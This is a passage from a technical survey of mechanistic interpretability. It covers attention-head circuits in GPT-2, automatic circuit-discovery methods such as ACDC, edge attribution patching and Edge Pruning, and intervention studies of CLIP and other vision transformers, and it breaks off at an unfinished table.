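McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. The heads may prevent overconfidence, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They may also correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

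### Grammar and meaning

Verb conjugation can't be solved by copying a word from the prompt, because the model has to choose "walks" after "Alice" but "walk" after "Alice and Bob". In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) ranked the heads by how much the answer changed when each took its value from a contrasting prompt. Africa then added heads to a circuit in that order and kept those that improved accuracy. During this process, the heads outside the circuit took their values from other inputs.

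| Prompts | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One singular name | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural subject | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All complications together | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The model chooses between two forms, so guessing would give 0.50. The 12-head circuit performs close to the full model, but the full model does poorly on those prompts, with an accuracy of 0.63 in another of Africa's tests. All the subjects in the simplest setting are singular, so a circuit that always favoured "walks" would get a perfect score without using the subject. The near-chance result on plurals gives little reason to think that this circuit tracks number. Africa is sceptical of the weak results too. The search adds heads one by one, so it can miss heads that help only in combination, and it ignores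 the MLPs. A circuit with 125 of the model's 144 heads is also too large to explain much.

Animacy depends on meaning more than grammar. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by a thing or an event. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, compared four models on such pairs, with GPT-2 small as the baseline. Since many nouns could follow each prompt, they took the average logit of about 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average logit of about 450 inanimate nouns. GPT-2 small gave the correct type of noun the higher average on both prompts in 49.5% of pairs, where chance would give 25%. They kept only these pairs and ran an automatic, gradient-based search for the circuit on 500 of them.

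The smallest circuit to pass Punzo and colleagues' threshold of 85% faithfulness had 1,342 edges, about 12% of the total, and reached 86%. When they removed the 20 highest-ranked of these edges from the full model, faithfulness fell to 1.4%, while removing any other set of 20 that they tried left it at 71% or higher. MLP 0 was by far the most important component, but it had little direct effect on the logits. Later MLPs contributed to them more directly.

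These 20 edges may carry only the verb's identity and nothing specific to animacy. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so any edge that later components depend on to distinguish the verbs will rank highly. MLP 0 also matters in name completion.

The circuit worked on only some new prompts. On passive sentences from another dataset, with the same nouns as answers, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the full model. When the answers were names instead of common nouns, the circuit's faithfulness fell to 53%. When both the sentences and the answers changed, its accuracy was 5%, compared with 86% for the full model. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for one form of the task, not a general mechanism for animacy.

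### Reuse of parts across tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether GPT-2 uses a separate circuit for every task. If it did, a complete list of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. The paper compares name completion with a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. A solved example comes first, to show the model that it should answer with a colour.

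The study first retraced the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 384 heads. The main stages were the same, but one notable difference was that the negative mover, head 19.1, attends to the repeated name instead of the right answer, so lowering that name's logit helps the model.

Path patching on Colored Objects gave a similar sequence:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before.
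2. Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, called content gatherers, bring information about the pencil to the last position.
3. Mover heads attend to the colours and copy one of them.

The circuits differ mainly in their second stage. In name completion, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from a name, whereas the content gatherers steer them toward an object. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers had no effect.

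Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage and found 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits. Of these, 25 (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the name-completion circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

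The full model answered Colored Objects correctly only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours, including the correct one. The negative mover mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is idle. Merullo and colleagues therefore made these four heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1) divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

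| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change caused no new mistakes. But the experimenter has to know which colours are wrong before redirecting the heads, so the experiment tests how the heads are connected and doesn't give the model a new ability. The gain from changing the negative mover alone is weak evidence of reuse, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they act mainly through the movers. After the change, the movers gave less attention to the wrong colours and about three times as much support to the right one, as expected from the name-completion circuit.

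Merullo and colleagues compared two other tasks to see whether any two circuits would overlap this much. The year-comparison circuit in GPT-2 medium shared 4 of its 18 components with Colored Objects and 3 with name completion. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components, all of them mover heads. The overlap between name completion and Colored Objects is therefore well above the overlap between unrelated tasks, but it may not hold in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, though the heads in these larger models still seemed to serve similar functions.

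Different teams have also arrived at the same heads in GPT-2 small while studying different tasks:

| Head | Role in one circuit | Role in another |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads in name completion | Previous-token heads in acronyms |
| 5.8 | Fuzzy induction head in name completion | Carries information about earlier words in acronyms |
| 8.11 | Fetches the start year in year comparison | Letter mover in acronyms |
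| 9.1 | Fetches the start year in year comparison | Successor head in sequences |
| 9.9 | Name mover in name completion | Letter mover in acronyms |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover in name completion | Letter mover in acronyms |

Five of the eight acronym heads are also in the 26-head name-completion circuit, compared with the one or two expected if the eight were chosen at random. Names like "name mover" and "letter mover" therefore describe what a head copies on one task, and the same head may copy many kinds of token. This makes the overlap less surprising, since tasks that end by copying a token from the prompt are likely to share heads for that step even if they choose the token differently.

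### Recurring heads and the choice of tasks

The same few types of attention head appear across studies. Some detect repetition or attend to the previous token, some carry information to the last position, and others copy a token or suppress it. Several of these types also occur in other models. Successor heads, for example, occur in Pythia and Llama 2. Findings are more consistent for these types than for complete circuits, whose size depends on the search method and the cutoff.

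The tasks are a poor sample of what GPT-2 does, because researchers mostly chose ones that looked tractable. Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects after noticing that it called for a strategy like the one in name completion. Researchers also filtered many of the prompts. García-Carrasco and colleagues kept only words that the tokenizer splits after the first letter, Lan and colleagues kept templates on which the right answer was at least twice as probable as the wrong one, and Punzo and colleagues dropped the half of their pairs that GPT-2 got wrong. Searches that find no simple circuit are also less likely to be published.

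The tidiest circuits come from tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as a name, a letter or a colour. The circuits for verb conjugation and animacy, which copying can't solve, were much larger or barely worked. The search methods also differed, so the tasks may not fully explain the difference.

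## Automatic search for circuits in GPT-2

Tracing a circuit by hand means patching the paths into one component, picking out the sources that matter, and repeating this for each source. This works when a few heads stand out at every stage, but it can't cover the whole model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and testing an edge takes one run of the model per prompt. Testing every edge separately on 50 prompts would take more than 1.6 million runs and still miss edges that matter only in combination.

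*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then decide what counts as a node, and then patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. Automatic search methods perform the third step.

### Deleting edges one at a time

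Conmy and colleagues' own algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), follows the order in which people trace circuits, from the output back to the input:

1. Start with the complete graph, a threshold $\tau$, and stored activations from the corrupted prompts.
2. Take the nodes in order, beginning with the logits.
3. For each edge into the node, replace its normal signal with the corrupted one. Edges deleted earlier stay corrupted.
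4. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from the full model's. If the change is below $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for what is left of the graph and $D_{\text{KL}}$ for the KL divergence, ACDC deletes edge $e$ if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

On the year comparison task, one run kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit traced by hand. They covered all five of that circuit's component types. On the name completion task, a coarser search that did not separate query, key and value inputs used 50 prompts from a single template and took eight minutes on an A100 GPU. It found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

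The search missed the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. To recover them, Conmy and colleagues had to lower the threshold from 0.0575 to 0.00398, which returned 443 edges and several heads that aren't in the hand-traced circuit. When they used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, the negative heads didn't appear at any threshold. Deleting a head that works against the right answer raises the logit difference, so the algorithm treats the deletion as an improvement.

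ACDC's results also depended on the metric. Conmy and colleagues scored each method by how well it separated the known circuit's edges from all others over a range of thresholds, where 1 is perfect and random choice gives about 0.5. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on name completion and 0.85 on year comparison, ahead of two adapted pruning methods. With the metrics from the original studies, it scored 0.59 and 0.46. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with one of those original metrics, so it shows what ACDC can find at a well-chosen threshold, which would be hard to choose without a known circuit for comparison.

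The reference circuits are also partly guesswork. Wang and colleagues had described classes of heads and the main links between them, so Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one class to every member of the next. The resulting reference circuit had 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually.

ACDC has a further weakness with components that can replace each other. Take a network that computes

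$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and suppose both inputs are 1. The output is 1. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Setting $y$ to 0 as well changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps the second edge. The search returns one of two equally good inputs, and the order of the tests decides which. In a model with as many backup heads as GPT-2 small, this can leave out real parts of the mechanism.

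### A gradient in place of each patch

ACDC is slow because every test needs a new run of the model. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast way to estimate the results of those runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

Let $L(e)$ be the metric as a function of the signal $e$ on one edge, with everything else held at its clean value. A Taylor expansion around the clean signal gives

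$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) = L(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\nabla L(e_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} H (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) + \dots$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the slope of the metric in each direction, and $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how that slope changes. Activation patching measures $L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}})$ exactly. EAP keeps only the first-order term:

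$$\text{score}(e) = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\nabla L(e_{\text{clean}}) .$$

If the metric were a straight-line function of the signal, the two would be equal.

EAP gets the signals from one run on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. It gets all the slopes from a single backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients for training. All edges into a component share the same slope, the gradient of the component's input, because that input is the sum of the edges and a small change in any of them changes the sum by the same amount. EAP then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

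Nanda estimated that attribution patching would be about 30,000 times faster than activation patching when applied to every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda's version estimates the effect of restoring clean activations, taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Nanda wrote that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as a head's output, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream, and recommended using it to generate hypotheses to test with slower methods.

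Syed and colleagues found that EAP matched the hand-traced circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. They could compare its estimates with activation patching only in the small docstring model, because patching every edge in GPT-2 small required too much compute. The estimates matched the patching results weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. In GPT-2 small, edges from the name movers had clearly negative scores and edges from the negative name movers had clearly positive ones, as expected. Scores for edges from previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads centred on zero, so the ranking was most informative about the heads closest to the output.

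Saturation is one way for an estimate to go wrong. Suppose the metric is

$$L(z) = \min(z, 1),$$

which rises with a signal $z$ until $z$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let the clean signal be 4 and the corrupted one 0. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the slope at 4 is zero, so the score is $(0-4)\times 0 = 0$. EAP would rank this edge among the least important in the model, although the metric depends on it completely.

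EAP can't use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. Before any patch, the divergence compares the model's predictions with themselves, so it is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. Because EAP estimates each edge's effect from this gradient, it would score every edge zero, including the edges that matter.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired these false zeros with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of a model's inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averages the results. For an edge from $u$ to $v$,

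$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v} ,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$.

In the example above, five steps put the signal at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is $-4 \times 0.2 = -0.8$, close to the true value of −1. More steps would bring it closer. The approximation is less accurate in GPT-2 because EAP-IG blends the token embeddings, which changes every later activation at once, whereas activation patching changes only one edge.

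Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG take about five times as long as EAP. They also changed how they select edges. They start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, so every selected edge has a path to the logits.

They tested circuits of up to 2,000 edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones.

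- On year comparison, EAP-IG's small circuits scored about 0.1 higher than EAP's. On naming the country of a capital city, the gap was at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, largely because EAP missed the edge from the token embeddings to MLP 0.
- On name completion, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen from real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

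EAP-IG did better than EAP on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its errors were only slightly smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with real patching, so the improvement doesn't come from accurate estimates. A simpler method, averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted ends, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from not relying on the clean prompt alone.

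Hanna and colleagues also showed why resemblance to a hand-traced circuit is a poor test of a search method. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the nodes in the name-completion circuit had a faithfulness of zero. On year comparison, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%. A circuit can have nearly all the right components and still fail because it lacks one essential connection. Syed and colleagues judged EAP better than ACDC by resemblance to hand-traced circuits, so their finding is weak evidence of whether the circuits work.

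Later methods still use a backward pass to save compute, but change what it computes. *EAP-GP* (2025) also addresses saturation, and replaces the straight path between the two inputs with one that adapts to the gradients. Its advantage varies by task and size. On a capital-city task with 99.2% of edges removed, it scored 83.5%, compared with 74.9% for EAP-IG and 44.0% for EAP. On subject-verb agreement with 97.2% removed, EAP-IG scored slightly higher than EAP-GP, at 99.2% to 98.8%.

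Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching in 2025. It replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among the components that produced it. The method needs no more passes than EAP.

### Detecting and correcting the error

None of these methods tells a researcher which scores to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, went back to the Taylor expansion for an answer. With $\delta$ for the change in a component's activation and $\hat\Delta$ for the attribution patching estimate, the largest part of the error is usually the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Dividing it by the estimate gives a reliability score:

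$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|} .$$

A value far below 1 means that the estimate is probably sound. Near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate corrects it. Storing $H$ would take far too much memory, but this term requires only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass can compute. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error in proportion to $1/K^2$.

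The term has to include the whole network's response. Earlier fixes used the curvature of the patched component itself, such as that of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between this local curvature and the curvature of the final metric, and a correction based on the local value produced errors above 750%.

The table gives their results for attention heads and MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a share of the full range of effects.

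| Method | Backward passes per component | Error on name completion | Error on year comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 18.1% | 44.1% |
| One-step correction | 2 | 12.0% | 33.8% |
| Five-step correction | 10 | 3.0% | 23.3% |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 10 | 3.3% | 33.0% |

The one-step correction removes about a third of the error on name completion and a quarter on year comparison, well below the 72–90% reduction that Zhang and Wang give for attention heads in general. In Pythia-410M it more than doubled the error on name completion, from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for one step. With five steps, the error fell to 18%. A single step would also fail on the saturated example above, since the second derivative at 4 is zero too.

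Because the correction needs extra passes for each component, Zhang and Wang suggest applying it only where $\tilde R$ is high. On name completion in GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. One of the flagged heads, 4.11, ranked 7th under real patching, 27th under attribution patching, and 12th after the correction. Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate-token head, though in Wang and colleagues' circuit it is a previous-token head.

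Even a perfect estimate of each single patch's effect would miss heads that can replace each other. The year-comparison result also comes from prompts corrupted by swapping in a random token, which is cruder than changing the start year.

### Learning a mask over the edges

Instead of scoring edges separately, a search can choose them all together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge from $j$ to $i$ a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean signal $y_j$ with its corrupted signal $\tilde y_j$. Component $i$ then receives

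$$\sum_{j} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j \big) .$$

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask to keep the predictions close to the full model's. A penalty pushes most of the mask values towards 0. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 converts each value to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each node its own mask, because it was hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone.

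Every component now receives a different mixture, so the model can't keep a single running sum in the residual stream. It has to store the output of every earlier component separately, which takes more memory.

The table compares three methods on name completion with many sentence templates. Each circuit leaves out about 96.6% of the edges, and all runs used one H100 GPU. Lower divergence means a more faithful circuit.

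| Method | Time, 200 prompts | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | Divergence, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. They used separate prompts for finding and testing circuits, which earlier comparisons had not done. On this task, an Edge Pruning circuit was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with more than twice as many edges (98.8% of edges removed versus 96.8%). The methods performed much more similarly on gendered pronouns and on name completion with a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges separately works well enough on simple tasks.

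The comparison doesn't include EAP-IG, so it overstates the gap between masks and the best gradient scores. Optimising a mask can also create the behaviour it is meant to find. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a two-layer model so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched it for a circuit that reproduced the original model's behaviour. An older method that learns a mask over nodes still made some progress, which means it was partly creating the behaviour. Testing on new prompts doesn't rule this out, since a subgraph that produces the right answers in a different way from the original model may do so on new prompts too.

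### One search policy for many behaviours

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead trained a single policy, a small network, to search for circuits in GPT-2 small by choosing which edges to cut. The training set had twelve behaviours, four variants each of name completion, year comparison and docstring completion.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first reduces the graph to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut everything leaving one component, or stop. The model then runs once to measure the faithfulness of what remains. The policy's reward is the change in

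$$w\left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ the faithfulness and $\tau$ a target for that behaviour. Because $\lambda$ is much larger than $w$, cutting edges pays off only while faithfulness stays near or above the target.

Khadka then froze the policy and tested it on seven behaviours that were not in its training, including acronyms, gendered pronouns and two kinds of logic puzzle. It returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges. Faithfulness was 0.83 on the puzzle "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is" and 0.84 on naming a country's capital. A short round of extra training on each behaviour raised faithfulness on the puzzle to 0.92 and cut its circuit from 1,175 edges to 290.

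The next table shows the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9. If a method did not reach 0.9, its score is in brackets. The figures for behaviours outside the training set include the extra training.

| Behaviour | In training set | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | Yes | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Year comparison | Yes | 84 | 100 | 464 |
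| Gendered pronouns | No | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Acronyms | No | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Subject-verb agreement | No | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Capital of a country | No | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smaller circuit on almost every behaviour, using 3,401 to 19,940 runs of the model. The policy used about 2,500, but the extra training added roughly 40,000 per behaviour and the original training took about 600,000. Khadka does not claim that the policy saves computation and presents the result as evidence that a network can learn to search for circuits.

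Some evidence supports that claim. Policies that started untrained had more than twice as long to learn a new behaviour, but their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the trained policy's on six of the seven behaviours. The trained policy also did more than follow the EAP-IG ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not have been in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone, and removing those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

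The overlap with earlier circuits is less persuasive. The policy's circuits contained 7 of the 8 known components for acronyms and 11 of the 12 for verb agreement. But this check counts only how many known components are present, and a circuit with more than 400 edges can include many others. Matching Africa's 12-head verb circuit is also weak evidence, because that circuit showed little sign of tracking whether the subject was plural.

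The first filtering step limits what the policy can find. Khadka left out induction because its circuit in GPT-2 small was so spread out that the filter would have had to keep about 16,000 edges.

### From a list of edges to an explanation

Every method here returns a list of edges, sometimes with scores. An entry might show that head 8.6 feeds the query of head 9.9, but not that the signal encodes where a repeated name first occurred. Wang and colleagues needed sentences with conflicting signals to learn that, which no search algorithm generates.

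A list of a circuit's parts can also combine separate functions of the same part. In the docstring model, head 1.4 does different things at two token positions. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a graph that didn't separate positions, so the resulting circuit couldn't distinguish the two functions.

The pronoun circuit by Mathwin and colleagues shows how a person can build on a search. They ran ACDC on prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he", and they gave the important token positions their own nodes. The result suggested a route with three stages:

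1. Head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the name.
2. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name, and their output goes through MLP 7 at the word "is".
3. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and promote the pronoun.

The search had unexpectedly pointed to "is", a word with no gender of its own. Mathwin and colleagues then checked the attention patterns in unmodified runs, used path patching to test the route through "is", and worked out how the model used the word.

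Circuits become harder to interpret as they grow. Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, and reduced its 3.9 million edges to a circuit of 1,041 that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and False". The circuit was right 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. They examined one small region by hand and left the rest uninterpreted.

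## Intervention studies of vision transformers

Researchers traced the circuits in GPT-2 by finding the important heads and then the connections between them. Most studies of vision transformers do only the first step. They observe or change selected heads, layers or image tokens, but do not trace how these are connected.

### Labelling CLIP's heads with text

The final state of the class token is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so Gandelsman and colleagues could measure what each one adds directly to CLIP's image vector, much as direct logit attribution does in GPT-2. In three open versions of CLIP, they replaced these direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Replacing those of all the MLPs lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Replacing those of the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first layer, made little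 difference until the last four layers, where accuracy fell sharply. The MLPs and earlier attention layers may still be essential, because the test didn't change what they pass to the last four layers.

CLIP gives images and texts vectors in the same space, so a sentence can label a direction in a head's output. The labelling method, TextSpan, takes a head's contributions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ on $K$ images and looks for a set of descriptions $T$ that explains as much of their variance as possible:

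$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \text{Proj}_T\,(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\text{Proj}_T$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the descriptions' directions. TextSpan has 3,498 sentences to choose from, which Gandelsman and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. It picks the sentence along whose direction the contributions vary most, removes that direction from the contributions and from the other sentences, and repeats.

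They applied this to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L, a 24-layer model. The top descriptions for some heads shared a theme, such as colours for head 22.11, textures for 23.12 and places for 22.2 (e.g. "Urban subway station"). Other heads had no clear theme. The labels also need some care, since head 23.10 is called a counting head but its top descriptions include "An image of the number 3", which involves no counting, as well as "Image with four people".

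The model classified 72.8% of ImageNet correctly with 60 descriptions per head and everything else replaced by averages, compared with 75.3% normally. This is limited evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because each head can write in only 64 dimensions, and 60 suitable directions would preserve most of its output whatever their labels. The descriptions also preserved more accuracy than random directions did at every set size, which is more informative.

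A stronger test of the labels is to remove heads and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Gandelsman and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify water birds on land and land birds on water. If it does so because location heads encode the background, removing these heads should improve accuracy. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the combinations of bird and background.

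| Model | Unmodified | Ten random heads removed (best of five tries) | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads helped most in all three models. In ViT-L, it gained 25 points, but removing the best random choice of heads gained 10, so part of the gain may not depend on what the heads do. In ViT-H, removing the location heads gained only 6 points.

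Gandelsman and colleagues also summed the same terms by image token and used the resulting maps to separate objects from their backgrounds. This method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

### Heads that read text in images

Writing in an image easily misleads CLIP, which may classify a photograph of a dog as a banana if the word "banana" is on it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible in five sizes of CLIP. They first trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify either the object or the written word from the class token after each layer. The object became gradually easier to identify with depth, while the word was hard to identify until about halfway through the model and then quickly became easy.

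To find the heads, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on that area. They then went through the heads in order of this score:

1. Set what the head adds to the class token to zero, and leave its effect on the image tokens alone.
2. If accuracy on images with misleading text doesn't improve, put the head back and try the next one.
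3. If it does improve, keep the head switched off, provided that accuracy on ordinary images stays within 1 percentage point of the original.
4. Stop when a head breaks this limit, or after ten failures in a row.

In ViT-B, the method switched off 8 of the 144 heads. Accuracy on images with misleading text rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. Across the five models, the gains were 17 to 22 points. The method also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on photographs with words handwritten on sticky notes, which were not used to select the heads.

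Two further results support the claim that these heads carry text. Hufe and colleagues found that misleading text had less effect when they forced the heads to attend to the class token instead of the image, and more effect when they forced more attention onto the image. The modified models also scored 8 to 30 points lower on a word-recognition test.

The heads don't account for the whole effect, however. Detecting and blurring the text worked better than switching off the heads in every model. In ViT-G, blurring raised accuracy to 79.6%, while switching off the heads raised it to 68.8%. The modified model lost less than a point on ordinary images, so most of this gap probably comes from text information that still reaches the class token through other heads. Text information also remains in the image tokens, which many vision-language models use directly.

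Hufe and colleagues call the selected heads a circuit, but they didn't test the connections between them. The next section covers searches for the connections behind text-in-image attacks.

### Judging whether two objects match

To judge whether two objects are the same, a model has to represent each object and then compare them. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for these steps in vision transformers fine-tuned on two tasks. In the first, the model classifies whether two objects in an image match in both shape and colour. In the second, it classifies whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Each object fits exactly into one image patch or a block of four, so particular image tokens belong to particular objects, much as tokens in a prompt belong to particular words.

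A 12-layer CLIP model reached 99.3% accuracy on the first task and 98.3% on the second. In its early layers, an object's tokens attended mostly to the same object. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked in layer 6 on the first task and layer 5 on the second. On the second task, attention between the pairs came next. Lepori and colleagues call the early phase, with attention mostly within objects, perceptual and the later phase, with attention between objects, relational.

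One study tested the perceptual stage by changing one property of an object at a time. It used an optimiser to find one group of directions in the residual stream that held an object's colour, and another that held its shape. If two objects differ only in colour, copying the matching colour from another image into one of them should change the model's answer from "different" to "same". This worked in the early layers, but from layer 5 onwards it succeeded no more often than chance.

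The comparison can also work for colours and shapes the model hasn't seen. Lepori and colleagues gave both objects the same artificial colour vector and checked whether the model's answer changed to "same". Sums of two real colour vectors often worked, and blends worked less well. Random vectors didn't work at all, so the vectors have to resemble real ones.

For the relational stage, they trained a probe to read from each pair's tokens whether the pair matched. It succeeded from about layer 5 onwards. They then added the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair, which should change the model's final answer. The answer changed reliably when they did this at layer 5 but not in later layers, where the probe could still read the information. Adding the direction for the relation a pair already had made little difference, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

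These interventions are better evidence for the two stages than the attention patterns are. A model pre-trained to fill in missing parts of images reached 98.0% on the first task with no clear division between stages. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions, showed both stages on realistic 3D scenes but scored only 48.0%, while CLIP scored 93.9%. The two stages are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the task. Lepori and colleagues left identifying the heads and MLPs behind each stage to future work, so they describe an algorithm but not the circuit that implements it.

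### Information that is present but not used

The probe results after layer 5 are an example of a wider problem, which Huang and Chang (2025) examined in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes on a grid. For pairs of images, one with two objects and one with the second object removed, they copied activations from one run to the other, layer by layer. They also trained probes to read the count.

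| Activation copied | Layers where the model's answer changes | Can a probe read the count there? |
|---|---|---|
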